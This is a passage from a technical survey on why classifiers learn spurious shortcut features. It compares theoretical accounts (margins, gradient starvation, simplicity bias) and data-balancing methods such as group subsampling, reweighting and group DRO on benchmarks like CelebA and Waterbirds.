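where the second number is the label itself, $\delta$ is a list of $d - 2$ noise numbers and $B$ makes the spurious number larger than the core one. With $B = 10$, a weight of only 0.1 on the spurious number gives a majority example a margin of 1 and adds just 0.01 to the squared norm. Getting the same margin from the core number takes a weight of 1, which adds 1. The shortcut is cheap because of its scale, although it is less accurate than the core feature.

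The classifier still has to fit the minority examples, and it can use the noise numbers to do so. If it adds up the minority's noise vectors and uses the result as weights, each minority example's margin rises in proportion to $d$, while the margins of majority examples change randomly by an amount that grows only with $\sqrt{d}$. With enough noise numbers, the classifier can fit all the minority examples and still classify the majority correctly.

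Puli and colleagues trained such a model on 1,000 examples with $d = 300$, $B = 10$ and a shortcut that was right 90% of the time. Training accuracy reached 100% and the loss fell to around $10^{-9}$. On test data in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, accuracy stayed below 40%. The model was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut held and about 30% of those where it failed.

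Their Theorem 1 applies to large datasets in which fewer than a tenth of the examples are in the minority. If $d$ and $B$ are large enough, the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the spurious number than on the core one with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Its accuracy on new minority examples is then no better than chance. A corollary extends this result to models with fewer parameters than training examples, but the largest minority share it allows shrinks as the dataset grows.

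The researchers conclude from the corollary that shortcut learning doesn't require overparameterisation. This is true if overparameterisation means having more parameters than examples. But the model in the experiment could fit all 1,000 examples and had 298 noise numbers it could use to fit about 100 exceptions, so memorisation is still involved. Their result instead refutes the idea that a model always relies on the feature with the fewest exceptions.

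To discourage the shortcut, Puli and colleagues proposed making all the margins equal instead of maximising the smallest one. In their model, a classifier with the same margin on every training example must put all its weight on the core number, provided there are more examples than parameters. They designed loss functions that start to rise once a margin passes a threshold, and report that these reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

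### Gradient starvation

Cross-entropy may also favour shortcuts through the order in which a model learns features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

The network relies on the shortcut because the loss flattens as an example's margin grows. An example with margin $m$ affects the weights in proportion to $1/(1 + e^m)$, which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but only 0.007 at a margin of 5. If a network learns gender first and so classifies most of the photographs confidently, those photographs almost stop contributing to training, and the network learns little about hair from them. The blond men still contribute strongly, but there are few of them, and a large network can fit them individually.

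Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this idea into a theorem. They studied very wide networks in a regime where the output is nearly a linear function of the parameters. There they split what a network learns into separate directions, or features, each with a strength $s_j$ and a final response $z_j^*$ that measures how much the trained network uses it. For two slightly coupled features with $s_1 > s_2$, they proved that

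$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}s_1^2} < 0$$

so making the stronger feature stronger still reduces the network's use of the weaker one. The theorem covers cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights. Its "features" are mathematical directions, though, and nothing guarantees that one of them corresponds to gender and another to hair.

A small experiment shows the effect more directly. The researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisers did not restore the curved boundary.

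Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, penalises large outputs instead of large weights, so the network can't become extremely confident based on one feature. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% without using gender labels in the training loss, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The result fits the starvation account, but other explanations are possible. The CelebA version used separate settings for blond and non-blond images, which could also have compensated for the rarity of the blond class. Limiting the outputs would also keep the margins closer together, as Puli and colleagues recommend.

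Pezeshki and colleagues also tested the method on digits whose colour was a misleading clue. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, but the network had still learned the colour. When they removed the digits and left only the colour, the network was wrong about 90% of the time, with or without the method. The method improved accuracy on complete images because the network had also learned the shapes and was less confident about the colour.

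### Simplicity bias

Another explanation is that neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that works. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary it needs. A feature needs only one piece if one class has low values and the other has high values, but several if the classes alternate in slabs as the value increases.

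The researchers proved their main theorem for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The data had two features that each predicted the label perfectly, one with a single cut and the other with two, along with many noise inputs. After brief training, the network had almost no test error, but its weights on the simpler feature were roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the more complex one, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The weights on the more complex feature had barely moved from their random starting values.

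The researchers stacked an MNIST digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph to make each image. Every image in one class combined a zero with a car, and every image in the other combined a one with a truck. They trained four standard image networks on these pairs, then shuffled either the digits or the photographs across the test images. Shuffling the photographs made no difference to the networks' answers, while shuffling the digits made them no more accurate than chance. Yet one of the networks, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

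Networks can prefer a simple feature even when more complex ones are more accurate. In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each complex feature always did. The networks relied entirely on the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on test data. When the researchers removed that feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%.

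This experiment is hard to explain if networks simply rely on whichever features leave the fewest examples to memorise. The complex features left none to memorise, whereas the simple one gave no useful information about 10% of the examples. The networks nevertheless had training accuracies between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have fitted most of those examples in a way that didn't carry over to new data, apparently by memorising them.

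It is unclear how well this applies to photographs. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that real spurious features are simple. That seems plausible for the backgrounds in Waterbirds, but in CelebA the core feature, light hair, looks at least as simple as whatever distinguishes male from female faces. Networks may also ignore core features less completely in photographs than in these artificial datasets, since experiments that retrain only the last layer suggest that the earlier layers often represent the core feature.

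The lack of a general definition of "feature" is part of the difficulty. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data for this reason, and they offer a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer. In Bombari and Mondelli's summary, such a network is simple if its behaviour barely changes when its input is reduced to a few directions.

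### Shortcuts in regression

Bombari and Mondelli studied linear regression with squared error, which allows very precise results. The label depends only on the core feature and some random noise, so the spurious feature adds no information once the core feature is known. With enough data, ordinary regression doesn't depend on the spurious feature on average, but penalising large weights makes the model depend on it.

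A version with one core number and one spurious number shows why. Suppose both have variance 1 and their correlation is $\alpha$, and let $\tau$ be the effective strength of the penalty. If the true coefficients are 1 for the core number and 0 for the spurious one, penalised regression on plentiful data gives

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{core}} = \frac{1 + \tau - \alpha^2}{(1+\tau)^2 - \alpha^2}, \qquad \hat\theta_{\mathrm{spu}} = \frac{\alpha\tau}{(1+\tau)^2 - \alpha^2}$$

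With no penalty, the coefficients are correct. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the core coefficient is about 0.81 and the spurious one is about 0.14. The penalty shrinks the core coefficient, and the correlated spurious feature makes up for part of that reduction, because two moderate coefficients have a smaller squared norm than one large one.

The full analysis represents each feature as a long list of numbers. The bound on spurious dependence is higher when the spurious feature is closely tied to the core feature, and when most of the spurious feature's variation lies in a few directions. Bombari and Mondelli treat the second property as a measure of simplicity. They tested its effect by altering the backgrounds of CIFAR-10 pictures of boats and trucks to spread the variation more evenly across directions. The model depended less on the background as the variation became more even.

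The same analysis shows a trade-off between avoiding the shortcut and doing well on familiar data. Raising the penalty slightly from zero lowers the test loss on data like the training data but increases the model's dependence on the spurious feature. The researchers proved this for a core feature with evenly spread variation and a dataset that is large compared with the number of inputs. Under those conditions, tuning the penalty for the best ordinary test loss makes the model rely on the spurious feature. That reliance helps as long as boats keep appearing against blue water, but it increases the error once objects and backgrounds no longer go together.

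Model size enters through a second theorem. Bombari and Mondelli showed that a regression on a very large number $p$ of random features gives almost the same predictions as plain linear regression with a penalty of

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{p}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty that the developer sets, $d$ is the length of each feature, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu$ measure the linear and non-linear parts of the function that produces the random features. Even with $\lambda = 0$, the first term in the brackets remains. A very wide model therefore behaves as though it had a penalty on its weights, and it relies on the spurious feature accordingly.

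The first term doesn't contain $p$, so when $\lambda = 0$, once a model of this kind is wide enough, making it wider shouldn't change its reliance on the shortcut. This agrees loosely with the finding that classifiers trained in the standard way had poor worst-group error at every size, though they minimised a different loss.

### Where the explanations disagree

The accounts differ most over what makes a shortcut attractive. The shortcut has little noise in the model of Sagawa and colleagues, a large scale in that of Puli and colleagues, and a simple boundary in the experiments of Shah and colleagues. These properties could all matter, in different datasets or together. The accounts are easiest to tell apart when the core feature predicts every label perfectly. If the model only minimised the number of examples it had to memorise, it would then use the core feature, but in several of the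 experiments above it didn't. The more general principle that the model prefers the solution with the smallest norm is more consistent with these results, because using a perfect feature can still require large weights.

Neither simplicity bias nor gradient starvation explains by itself why *larger* reweighted models did worse. Gender should be about as simple a clue for a narrow network as for a wide one, but only the wide one can memorise the blond men. The experiments on model size are therefore good evidence that the capacity to memorise matters, whatever makes the shortcut attractive.

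Cross-entropy can't be the whole cause either. The theorem of Shah and colleagues uses the hinge loss, and Bombari and Mondelli found reliance on shortcuts with squared error. Their results also suggest a limit to the equal-margins remedy. Squared error without a penalty is lowest when every example has the same margin, and with more examples than parameters, training on it avoids the shortcut on average, much as Puli and colleagues would expect. A very wide model can also make all its margins equal by fitting every label exactly, but it may still rely on the spurious feature. The proof that equal margins remove the shortcut doesn't extend to models with more parameters than examples.

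Balancing the data would have been impossible for the stacked images of Shah and colleagues, because the digit and the photograph always agreed, so there was no minority group to weight or keep. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can harm some groups even in balanced data without obvious shortcuts, because some groups are more complex for a model than others.

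If the training data includes minority examples, the memorisation account implies that discarding majority examples should weaken the model's preference for the shortcut. Suppose we keep the 300 minority examples from the earlier count and only 300 of the 2,700 majority ones. A model that uses the shortcut must still memorise 300 examples, but one that uses the core feature now has to memorise only about 95.

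## Removing examples versus weighting them

Group subsampling randomly deletes examples from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. It corrects the same imbalance as reweighting, and in large models it worked far better, even though it discards most of the data.

### The method and the 2020 test

The procedure starts by sorting the training examples into groups $D_g$ by label and spurious attribute. From each group it draws a random subset, without replacement, of the size of the smallest group:

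$$D_g^{\mathrm{ss}} \subseteq D_g, \qquad |D_g^{\mathrm{ss}}| = \min_{g'} |D_{g'}|$$

Subsampling cuts each group to the size of the smallest, then pools the subsets and applies standard training. In CelebA this keeps all 1,387 blond men, 6% of the blond women and about 2% of each non-blond group. The four groups of 1,387 add up to 5,548 pictures, or 3.4% of the training set. The Waterbirds training set shrinks from 4,795 pictures to 224.

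Sagawa and colleagues compared a large network trained on the 5,548 CelebA pictures with their best reweighted model, a width-1 network trained on all 162,770. The table also includes their large network under standard training.

| CelebA | Pictures | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, standard training | 162,770 | 4.6% | above 50% |
| Small, reweighted | 162,770 | 11.3% | 25.6% |
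| Large, subsampled | 5,548 | 11.1% | 15.1% |

The gap between 25.6% and 15.1% would be about 19 photographs among the 180 of blond men in the test set, so its exact size is uncertain. The difference between the large networks is much clearer, with a worst-group error above 60% under reweighting and 15.1% under subsampling. The subsampled networks also trained for 500 passes through their data instead of 50, so they trained on each photograph of a blond man ten times as often. Despite this greater opportunity to memorise those photographs, they still did well on new ones.

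Subsampling also reversed the effect of model size. On CelebA, Waterbirds and the simulated data, larger models trained on subsampled data had lower average and worst-group error than smaller ones. But subsampling reduced average accuracy compared with standard training. The large network made about 65 more mistakes per 1,000 faces.

Subsampled models also needed less tuning. On Waterbirds and the simulated data, the researchers varied the L2 penalty from $10^{-9}$ to 100 in models with 10,000 random features. The subsampled models had reasonable worst-group error at most settings, while the reweighted ones did best with a penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit to the training data. On CelebA, even a penalty a thousand times the default did not make large reweighted networks better than small ones.

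### Why deletion works when weights do not

For any fixed classifier $w$, the two methods measure the same thing. If we average the subsampled loss over all the random subsets we might have drawn, we get

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{R}_{\mathrm{ss}}(w)\big] = \frac{1}{4}\sum_g \hat{R}_g(w) = \frac{1}{4}\hat{R}_{\mathrm{rw}}(w)$$

Reweighting gives a less noisy loss than removing examples, because it uses all the data. Sagawa and colleagues note that earlier work on imbalanced data had usually found reweighting at least as good. But a large model can bring either loss close to zero, so the result depends on which solution training reaches. For a linear model on separable data, that solution is the maximum-margin classifier. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a short argument for why the example weights don't affect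 this classifier. Suppose all the weights are whole numbers. Giving an example a weight of 117 is then the same as putting 117 copies of it in the dataset. Every copy adds the same constraint, $y^{(i)}(w \cdot x^{(i)}) \geq 1$, so the shortest weight vector that meets all the constraints stays the same.

Small weights fail for the same reason. A majority example with a weight of one in a million still imposes its full constraint in the limit. Only a weight of zero, which amounts to deleting the example, removes the constraint. Deletion changes the classifier if it removes some of the *support vectors*, the examples with the smallest margin, which determine the boundary. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues point out that subsampling probably does remove some, so it can work without regularisation.

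In the linear model from the previous section, balancing the data to 600 points moves the solution towards the core feature. Using the core feature leaves fewer examples to memorise than using the shortcut, and it also gives a clearly smaller norm, again with $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}} = 1$ and a noiseless shortcut.

| Smallest squared norm | Shortcut only | Core feature only |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 points, any positive weights | 1,080 | 1,390 |
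| Balanced 600 points | 600 | 280 |

The 600 in the bottom row comes from memorising every point. With equal groups, any weight on the spurious feature that raises the margins of 300 points lowers the margins of the other 300 by the same amount, so the shortest "shortcut" separator puts no weight on that feature.

This also explains why it makes sense to balance the groups completely. Deleting about 750 of the 2,700 majority points would make the core-only separator shorter than the shortcut-only one. But a separator can mix the two features, and as long as the majority group is larger, putting a little weight on the spurious feature helps more points than it hurts. In this model, that incentive disappears only when the groups are the same size, apart from chance differences between the samples.

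The same symmetry helps when the core feature is perfect, which the number of memorised examples can't explain. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues built a linear example with 1,200 noise features and a core feature that separates the classes almost without error. They gave the spurious feature four times the scale, so that the model learned it faster. With standard training, the model relied on the spurious feature and memorised the minority examples. Subsampling led the model to use the core feature. Reweighting did too, but only when the researchers stopped training at the right moment.

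### Stopping before the weights fade

Weights do have an effect before training reaches its limit. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) works out this effect in a simplified model trained with squared error, where every training example has its own freely adjustable features. Half the classes have $R$ times as many examples as the other half.

Under standard training, this model learns to tell the large classes apart first, then to tell large classes from small ones, and finally to tell the small classes apart. The first step takes roughly $1/\sqrt{R}$ times as long as the last. Weighting each example in inverse proportion to the square root of its class size makes the model learn all these distinctions at about the same speed, but doesn't change its final outputs.

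A small network trained on four digits from MNIST, two with 100 examples each and two with 10, showed the same order. Standard training separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, the network had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. These measurements come from training images, and the imbalance was between classes, with no spurious attribute. They show that weights speed up the learning of rare classes, but not that the model learns the core feature.

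Other evidence also indicates that the effect is temporary. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that weighting examples changed a network's predictions on CIFAR-10 photographs early in training, but the differences later faded, though an L2 penalty preserved some of them. Across the four datasets that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues studied, training without early stopping and strong penalties lowered worst-group accuracy by 12 points for reweighting but only 1.5 for subsampling.

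Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also noticed that reweighting with an early stop resembles subsampling. They reweighted by upsampling, which means drawing training examples at random, with replacement, so that each group turns up equally often. In 162,770 draws from CelebA, each blond man appears about 29 times, while a non-blond person appears 0.6 times on average. Many non-blond people don't appear at all. After $k$ draws from $N_{\mathrm{maj}}$ majority examples, the expected number of different ones that the model has seen is

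$$N_{\mathrm{maj}}\left(1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{N_{\mathrm{maj}}}\Big)^{k}\right)$$

The term $(1 - 1/N_{\mathrm{maj}})^k$ is the probability that $k$ draws all miss a given example. The researchers report that their best upsampled CelebA model stopped after three epochs, or passes, so it had seen only 44% of the majority examples, which amounts to subsampling them.

The 44% seems to be an error. If an epoch is 162,770 draws and the majority is the 138,503 non-blond people, the formula gives 44% after one epoch and 83% after three. According to the paper's table of settings, the best run stopped at 6.2 epochs, by which time the model would have seen 97%. An upsampled model that stops early therefore probably sees most of the majority examples.

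Weighting may still resemble removing examples, though less closely. After three epochs, the model has trained on each blond man about 88 times but on a typical non-blond person only once or twice, so it has had little chance to memorise the majority pictures in which the hair is hard to make out. In the linear model, the need to memorise such examples keeps a large model from relying on the core feature. If training stops before the model has fitted them, it doesn't have to memorise them, much as if they had been removed.

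### Whether the discarded examples would have helped

The linear model of Sagawa and colleagues has very many noise features, but *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) found that extra majority examples can do harm even with one or two features. Whether they do depends on the *tails* of the data, meaning how far its extreme values reach.

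Suppose two classes have the same spread along a single feature. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the highest point of the lower class and the lowest point of the upper class. Larger samples tend to extend further from the mean. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 is about 3.9. If the lower class has 10,000 examples and the upper class has 100, the boundary therefore sits about 0.7 standard deviations too close to the upper class. Discarding 9,900 examples from the lower class moves the boundary back to the middle, on average.

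If the values are instead spread evenly over a fixed range, both samples reach almost to the end of their range, so the boundary hardly moves and discarding data does not help. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved versions of both results for broad families of distributions, assuming that a line can separate the classes.

In a simple model of spurious attributes, each group is a round cloud of points. Two groups with the same label have the same average core feature, but their centres lie $2\lVert\psi\rVert$ apart along the spurious one. The majority cloud reaches further out because it contains more points. If its extra reach exceeds $2\lVert\psi\rVert$, the minority cloud lies entirely inside it and no longer constrains the boundary. The classifier then converges to the one it would have learned without minority examples, and subsampling gives a lower worst-group error with high probability.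 If the extra reach becomes negligible compared with $2\lVert\psi\rVert$, the classifier trained on all the data converges to one that uses only the core feature, so there is no need to discard examples.

The harmful case is rather mild in practice. With normally distributed features and groups of 10,000 and 100 examples, the larger group's extremes lie only about 1.3 standard deviations further from its centre than the smaller group's do from theirs, so the two groups' centres must be closer together than that. The two classes must also be far enough apart to be separable. Together these conditions keep the spurious weight below about a fifth of the core weight, a much weaker shortcut than gender seems to be in CelebA.

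Chaudhuri and colleagues also report large gains on real data, with worst-group accuracy rising from 36% to 83% on CelebA and from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds. They refitted only the last layer on balanced data, after the network had learned its features from all the data. The experiment therefore supports balancing the data for the final classifier, but not withholding majority examples from the rest of the network. When they plotted the networks' main features, the groups did not look evenly spread, which suggests that tails could play a part.

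Majority examples might also be harmless but nearly useless. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2023) examines how much any algorithm could gain from majority examples. It measures excess error, the amount by which a classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible one, on test data with equal shares of both groups. The result is minimax, meaning it concerns the best algorithm on the problem that is hardest for it.

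Their data has a single feature between 0 and 1, and the only other assumption is that probabilities change gradually as the feature changes. When the groups are simply two classes, with $n_{\min}$ examples in the smaller one, every algorithm has a worst-case excess error of at least

$$\frac{1}{600\, n_{\min}^{1/3}}$$

The number of majority examples doesn't appear in the bound. Even a learner that knew the majority class perfectly would need minority examples to find where the minority class is more common. A simple method matches this rate by subsampling the larger class, dividing the range into about $n_{\min}^{1/3}$ bins and predicting the more common label in each bin. Subsampling is therefore optimal here up to a constant factor. Progress is slow for any method, since halving the bound takes eight times as many minority examples.

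The answer changes when the groups have different inputs but share the same relationship between input and label. Let $\tau$ be the overlap between the two groups' inputs, from 0 for none to 1 for identical distributions. The lower bound becomes

$$\frac{1}{200\,\big(n_{\min}(2 - \tau) + n_{\mathrm{maj}}\,\tau\big)^{1/3}}$$

With no overlap, majority examples again contribute nothing. They begin to contribute when $\tau$ is large compared with $n_{\min}/n_{\mathrm{maj}}$. If the majority is 100 times larger and the overlap is 10%, the bound is about 1.8 times lower than with no overlap. This allows for the possibility that a method using all the data could beat subsampling, but doesn't prove that one exists.

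Chatterji and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They started with 2,500 pictures of cats and 500 of dogs, and trained with weighted losses and early stopping. Adding dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about six points. Adding cats made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both in the original ratio was less than two points better than adding the dogs alone.

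These results explain why discarding data can do so little damage, but not why keeping it hurt the large reweighted networks on CelebA so much. They may also understate how much can be learned from majority examples. The theory assumes that groups are connected only through similar inputs, whereas blond hair looks much the same on women and men. A method that exploited this could learn about the hair of blond men from 22,880 blond women. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that an algorithm must use such extra structure to beat subsampling.

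### Changing the loss instead

Wang and colleagues showed that a different loss function can make weights work in large models while keeping all the data. They blamed the failure on the *exponential tail* of the usual losses, which reduces a weight to a fixed shift of the margin. They replaced the tail with one that falls more slowly, such as $1/m^{\alpha}$ at a large margin $m$. A weight of $v$ then acts differently:

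$$\frac{v}{m^{\alpha}} = \left(\frac{m}{v^{1/\alpha}}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

Multiplying the loss by $v$ now has the same effect as *dividing* the margin by $v^{1/\alpha}$, and that effect stays the same however large the margins become. With $\alpha = 1$ and a weight of 117, a blond man with a margin of 1,170 counts like an unweighted example with a margin of 10. For linear models, Wang and colleagues proved that training converges to the direction that minimises

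$$\sum_i \frac{v_i}{\big(y^{(i)}\, w \cdot x^{(i)}\big)^{\alpha}}$$

among weight vectors of length 1 that classify every example correctly. The example weights $v_i$ remain in the formula.

The usual weights are too small for this loss. For two unequal classes and $\alpha = 1$, the theorem gives minority weights close to the cube of the imbalance, so a class that is ten times rarer needs a weight of about 1,000. The weights must be this large because, with far more inputs than examples, each example's margin comes mostly from its own noise. Raising an example's weight increases its margin, which reduces its influence on training, so its net influence grows only with the cube root of its weight.

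With cubed weights, the error on balanced test data falls towards zero as the problem grows, if the class centres are far enough apart. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier's error is at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe enough. The theory covers imbalanced classes, not spurious attributes.

The researchers tested the loss on spurious attributes by training a ResNet-50 on 2% of CelebA, with only 33 pictures in the smallest group, until it fitted every picture. Weighting the examples made little difference with cross-entropy, but with the new loss it raised accuracy on a group-balanced test set, and squaring the weights raised accuracy further. The new loss outperformed weighted cross-entropy by up to nine points across this task and a cats-and-dogs task with imbalanced classes. So balancing can help large models without discarding data. However, subsampling with ordinary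 cross-entropy was still a strong competitor, and the new loss required tuning both $\alpha$ and the power of the weights.

Another approach is to demand larger margins from rare groups. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, analysed the *vector-scaling loss*, which Kini and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. For an example in group $g$ with margin $m$, it is

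$$\ell = \omega_g \ln\big(1 + e^{-\Delta_g m + \iota_g}\big)$$

Here $\omega_g$ is an ordinary weight, $\iota_g$ shifts the margin by a fixed amount and $\Delta_g$ multiplies it. In a linear model on separable data, training converges to the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least $1/\Delta_g$, whatever the values of $\omega_g$ and $\iota_g$. If $\Delta_g$ is proportional to group size, a minority one-ninth the size of the majority has to reach a margin nine times as large.

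Requiring a larger margin on minority points greatly increases the weight norm needed to memorise them. In the linear model with all 3,000 points, suppose the 300 minority points need a margin of 9 and the rest a margin of 1. The smallest squared norm is then 27,000 with the shortcut alone and about 17,200 with the core feature alone, so minimising the norm favours the core feature even with no examples removed. A ratio of nine is too large in this model, because the best mixture of the two features gives the shortcut a negative weight. The multipliers therefore need tuning.

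Behnia and colleagues proved that, for any degree of imbalance, suitable multipliers can make the worst-group error approach zero as the number of inputs grows, provided that the signals grow quickly enough with it. They assumed bell-curve data, a core signal at least as strong as the spurious one, and a number of inputs that grows somewhat faster than the square of the number of examples. They also proved that if every $\Delta_g$ is 1, no choice of weights and fixed shifts makes the worst-group error approach zero when the imbalance is severe and the spurious signal is about as strong as the core one. Their results show that deletion is unnecessary in principle, but they tested them only on simulated data and didn't compare the loss with subsampling on photographs.

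More flexible weights can also compete with deletion. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method that learns a separate weight for each training example. Given the same number of group labels, its worst-group accuracy across four datasets was on average one point higher than that of a leading method that refits a network's last layer on balanced data. The learned weights for most majority-group examples were close to zero, which is nearly the same as deleting them.

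## How the balancing methods compare in tests

In theory, deleting common examples helps a large model more than giving them less weight, at least if the model trains long enough to fit all the training data. In practice, developers also tune the learning rate, penalise large model weights and stop training early, and any of these can narrow the gap between the methods. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared a broad range of methods under such conditions, with the same tuning budget for each.

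### Seven methods on four datasets

The researchers used two text datasets as well as CelebA and Waterbirds. MultiNLI is the sentence-contradiction task described earlier, with negation words such as "never" as the spurious attribute. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the spurious attribute is any mention of an identity, such as a gender, race or religion.

The tests compared seven methods. Five were standard training, reweighting classes or groups (by upsampling), and subsampling classes or groups. The other two were group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group, and Just Train Twice, which trains one model briefly and then trains a second on data that repeats the examples the first got wrong. For each method and dataset, the researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings, running each five times. They kept the settings and stopping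 point that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA, worst group | Mean of four datasets | Same mean, tuned on average accuracy | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 73.5 | 57.9 | 39 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 74.1 | 54.4 | 74 |
| Class reweighting | no | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 76.2 | 63.1 | 39 |
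| Class subsampling | no | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 69.6 | 45.2 | 19 |
| Group reweighting | yes | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 78.4 | 61.2 | 33 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 78.8 | 68.4 | 5 |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 39 |

The error bars are standard deviations over the five runs. On CelebA, the three methods that use group labels in training score too close together to rank, as do the four that don't. Even the 7.2-point gap between standard training and group DRO is a difference of only 13 of the 180 blond men in the test set. Group balancing still helps, but by five or six points.

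MultiNLI is the exception, with group DRO reaching 78.0% and the next best method, group reweighting, only 69.6%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too drastic for this dataset. Only 7% of its sentence pairs contain a negation word, so the model has to learn something better than the shortcut for the other 93% anyway. Group subsampling keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, so it discards nearly all the data to remove a mild correlation. Sagawa and colleagues had seen a similar result in 2019, when weighting the groups equally gave 64.8% there, slightly worse than standard training at 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Group DRO adjusts its weights during training, so it doesn't have to weight rare and common groups equally.

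Group subsampling has shorter running times, but an epoch on a subsampled dataset contains far fewer pictures. A fairer measure is the number of pictures processed in each method's best run. On CelebA, this number was about 45,000 for group subsampling and 2.5 million for group DRO. On Waterbirds, group subsampling needed so many more epochs that it processed slightly more pictures than group DRO.

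Group labels mattered more for choosing a model than for training it. When the researchers chose settings by average validation accuracy, every method lost between 10 and 24 points of worst-group accuracy. Class reweighting with group labels only in the validation set averaged 76.2%, whereas group subsampling with labels only in the training set averaged 68.4%. A developer who can label the attribute in only one set is therefore probably better off labelling the validation set. It also needs fewer labels, since CelebA has 19,867 validation images and 162,770 training images.

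### What tuning does to standard training

Standard training of a pretrained ResNet-50 scored 79.7% on CelebA in this comparison, but 41.1% in the 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues. The Waterbirds results also differ widely, at 85.5% in this comparison and 60.0% in the 2019 paper.

One difference is *weight decay*, which shrinks the model's weights a little each training step and, with the optimiser used here, is equivalent to an L2 penalty. The 41.1% came from a network with the usual strength of 0.0001, which memorised its training set. The best run of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used 0.1, a thousand times as much. A strong penalty makes memorisation harder, but it doesn't control which examples standard training gets right. When Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty to 0.1, worst-group accuracy fell to 37.8% on the test set and 40.4% on the training set. The network could no longer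 fit every training example, and errors on the few blond men added the least to the training loss.

The stopping time matters for a similar reason. After a short fixed training run, worst-group accuracy under standard training was 25.0% on CelebA and 6.7% on Waterbirds. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues instead measured validation accuracy throughout training and kept the best epoch, which on CelebA was around epoch 40 of 60. With 50 settings and 60 epochs, they had up to 3,000 versions of the network to choose from. If accuracy on blond men fluctuates during training, this search will find a high point.

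The search finds that high point only if the validation measure reflects it. A gain of 40 percentage points on blond men raises average validation accuracy by less than 0.4 points, so a developer who watched only the average could discard the better model because of a slight loss on the other groups.

These three choices can account for a large gap, but tuning on the worst group wasn't enough by itself. Sagawa and colleagues also searched over penalties and stopping times using worst-group validation accuracy, and standard training still reached only 47.8% on CelebA. Their search did not vary the learning rate or the batch size, whereas that of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues varied both. This could matter because the learning rate $\eta$ also controls how fast weight decay acts. With a penalty that contributes $\lambda w$ to the gradient, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the weights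 by

$$1 - \eta\lambda$$

before it adds what the model learns from the examples. The same $\lambda$ therefore has ten times the effect per step if the learning rate is ten times higher. The five best CelebA runs all combined a weight decay of 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.001 or 0.0001. This combination is a plausible cause of the remaining gap, but neither team ran an experiment to isolate it. Another possibility is that the search picked networks that lean towards "blond" for everyone, which would lower average accuracy. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues don't report average accuracy in their comparison, so this is hard to check.

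Scores for the methods that use group labels changed much less between the two papers. On CelebA, tuned group reweighting scored 83.3% in 2019 and 84.3% in the later comparison, while group DRO scored 88.9% and then 86.9%. Reweighting's advantage over standard training shrank from about 35 points to under five, almost entirely because standard training's score improved.

Many papers still use the low baseline. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports 84.3% for its own method, which finds minority examples by clustering, and 47.2% for standard training, a figure taken from *Just Train Twice*. The method scores 37 points above that baseline but less than five above tuned standard training. The low figure is a reasonable estimate of performance when a developer never considers gender. However, a method that uses gender labels to choose its settings is more fairly compared with standard training tuned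 in the same way.

### Balancing only the classes

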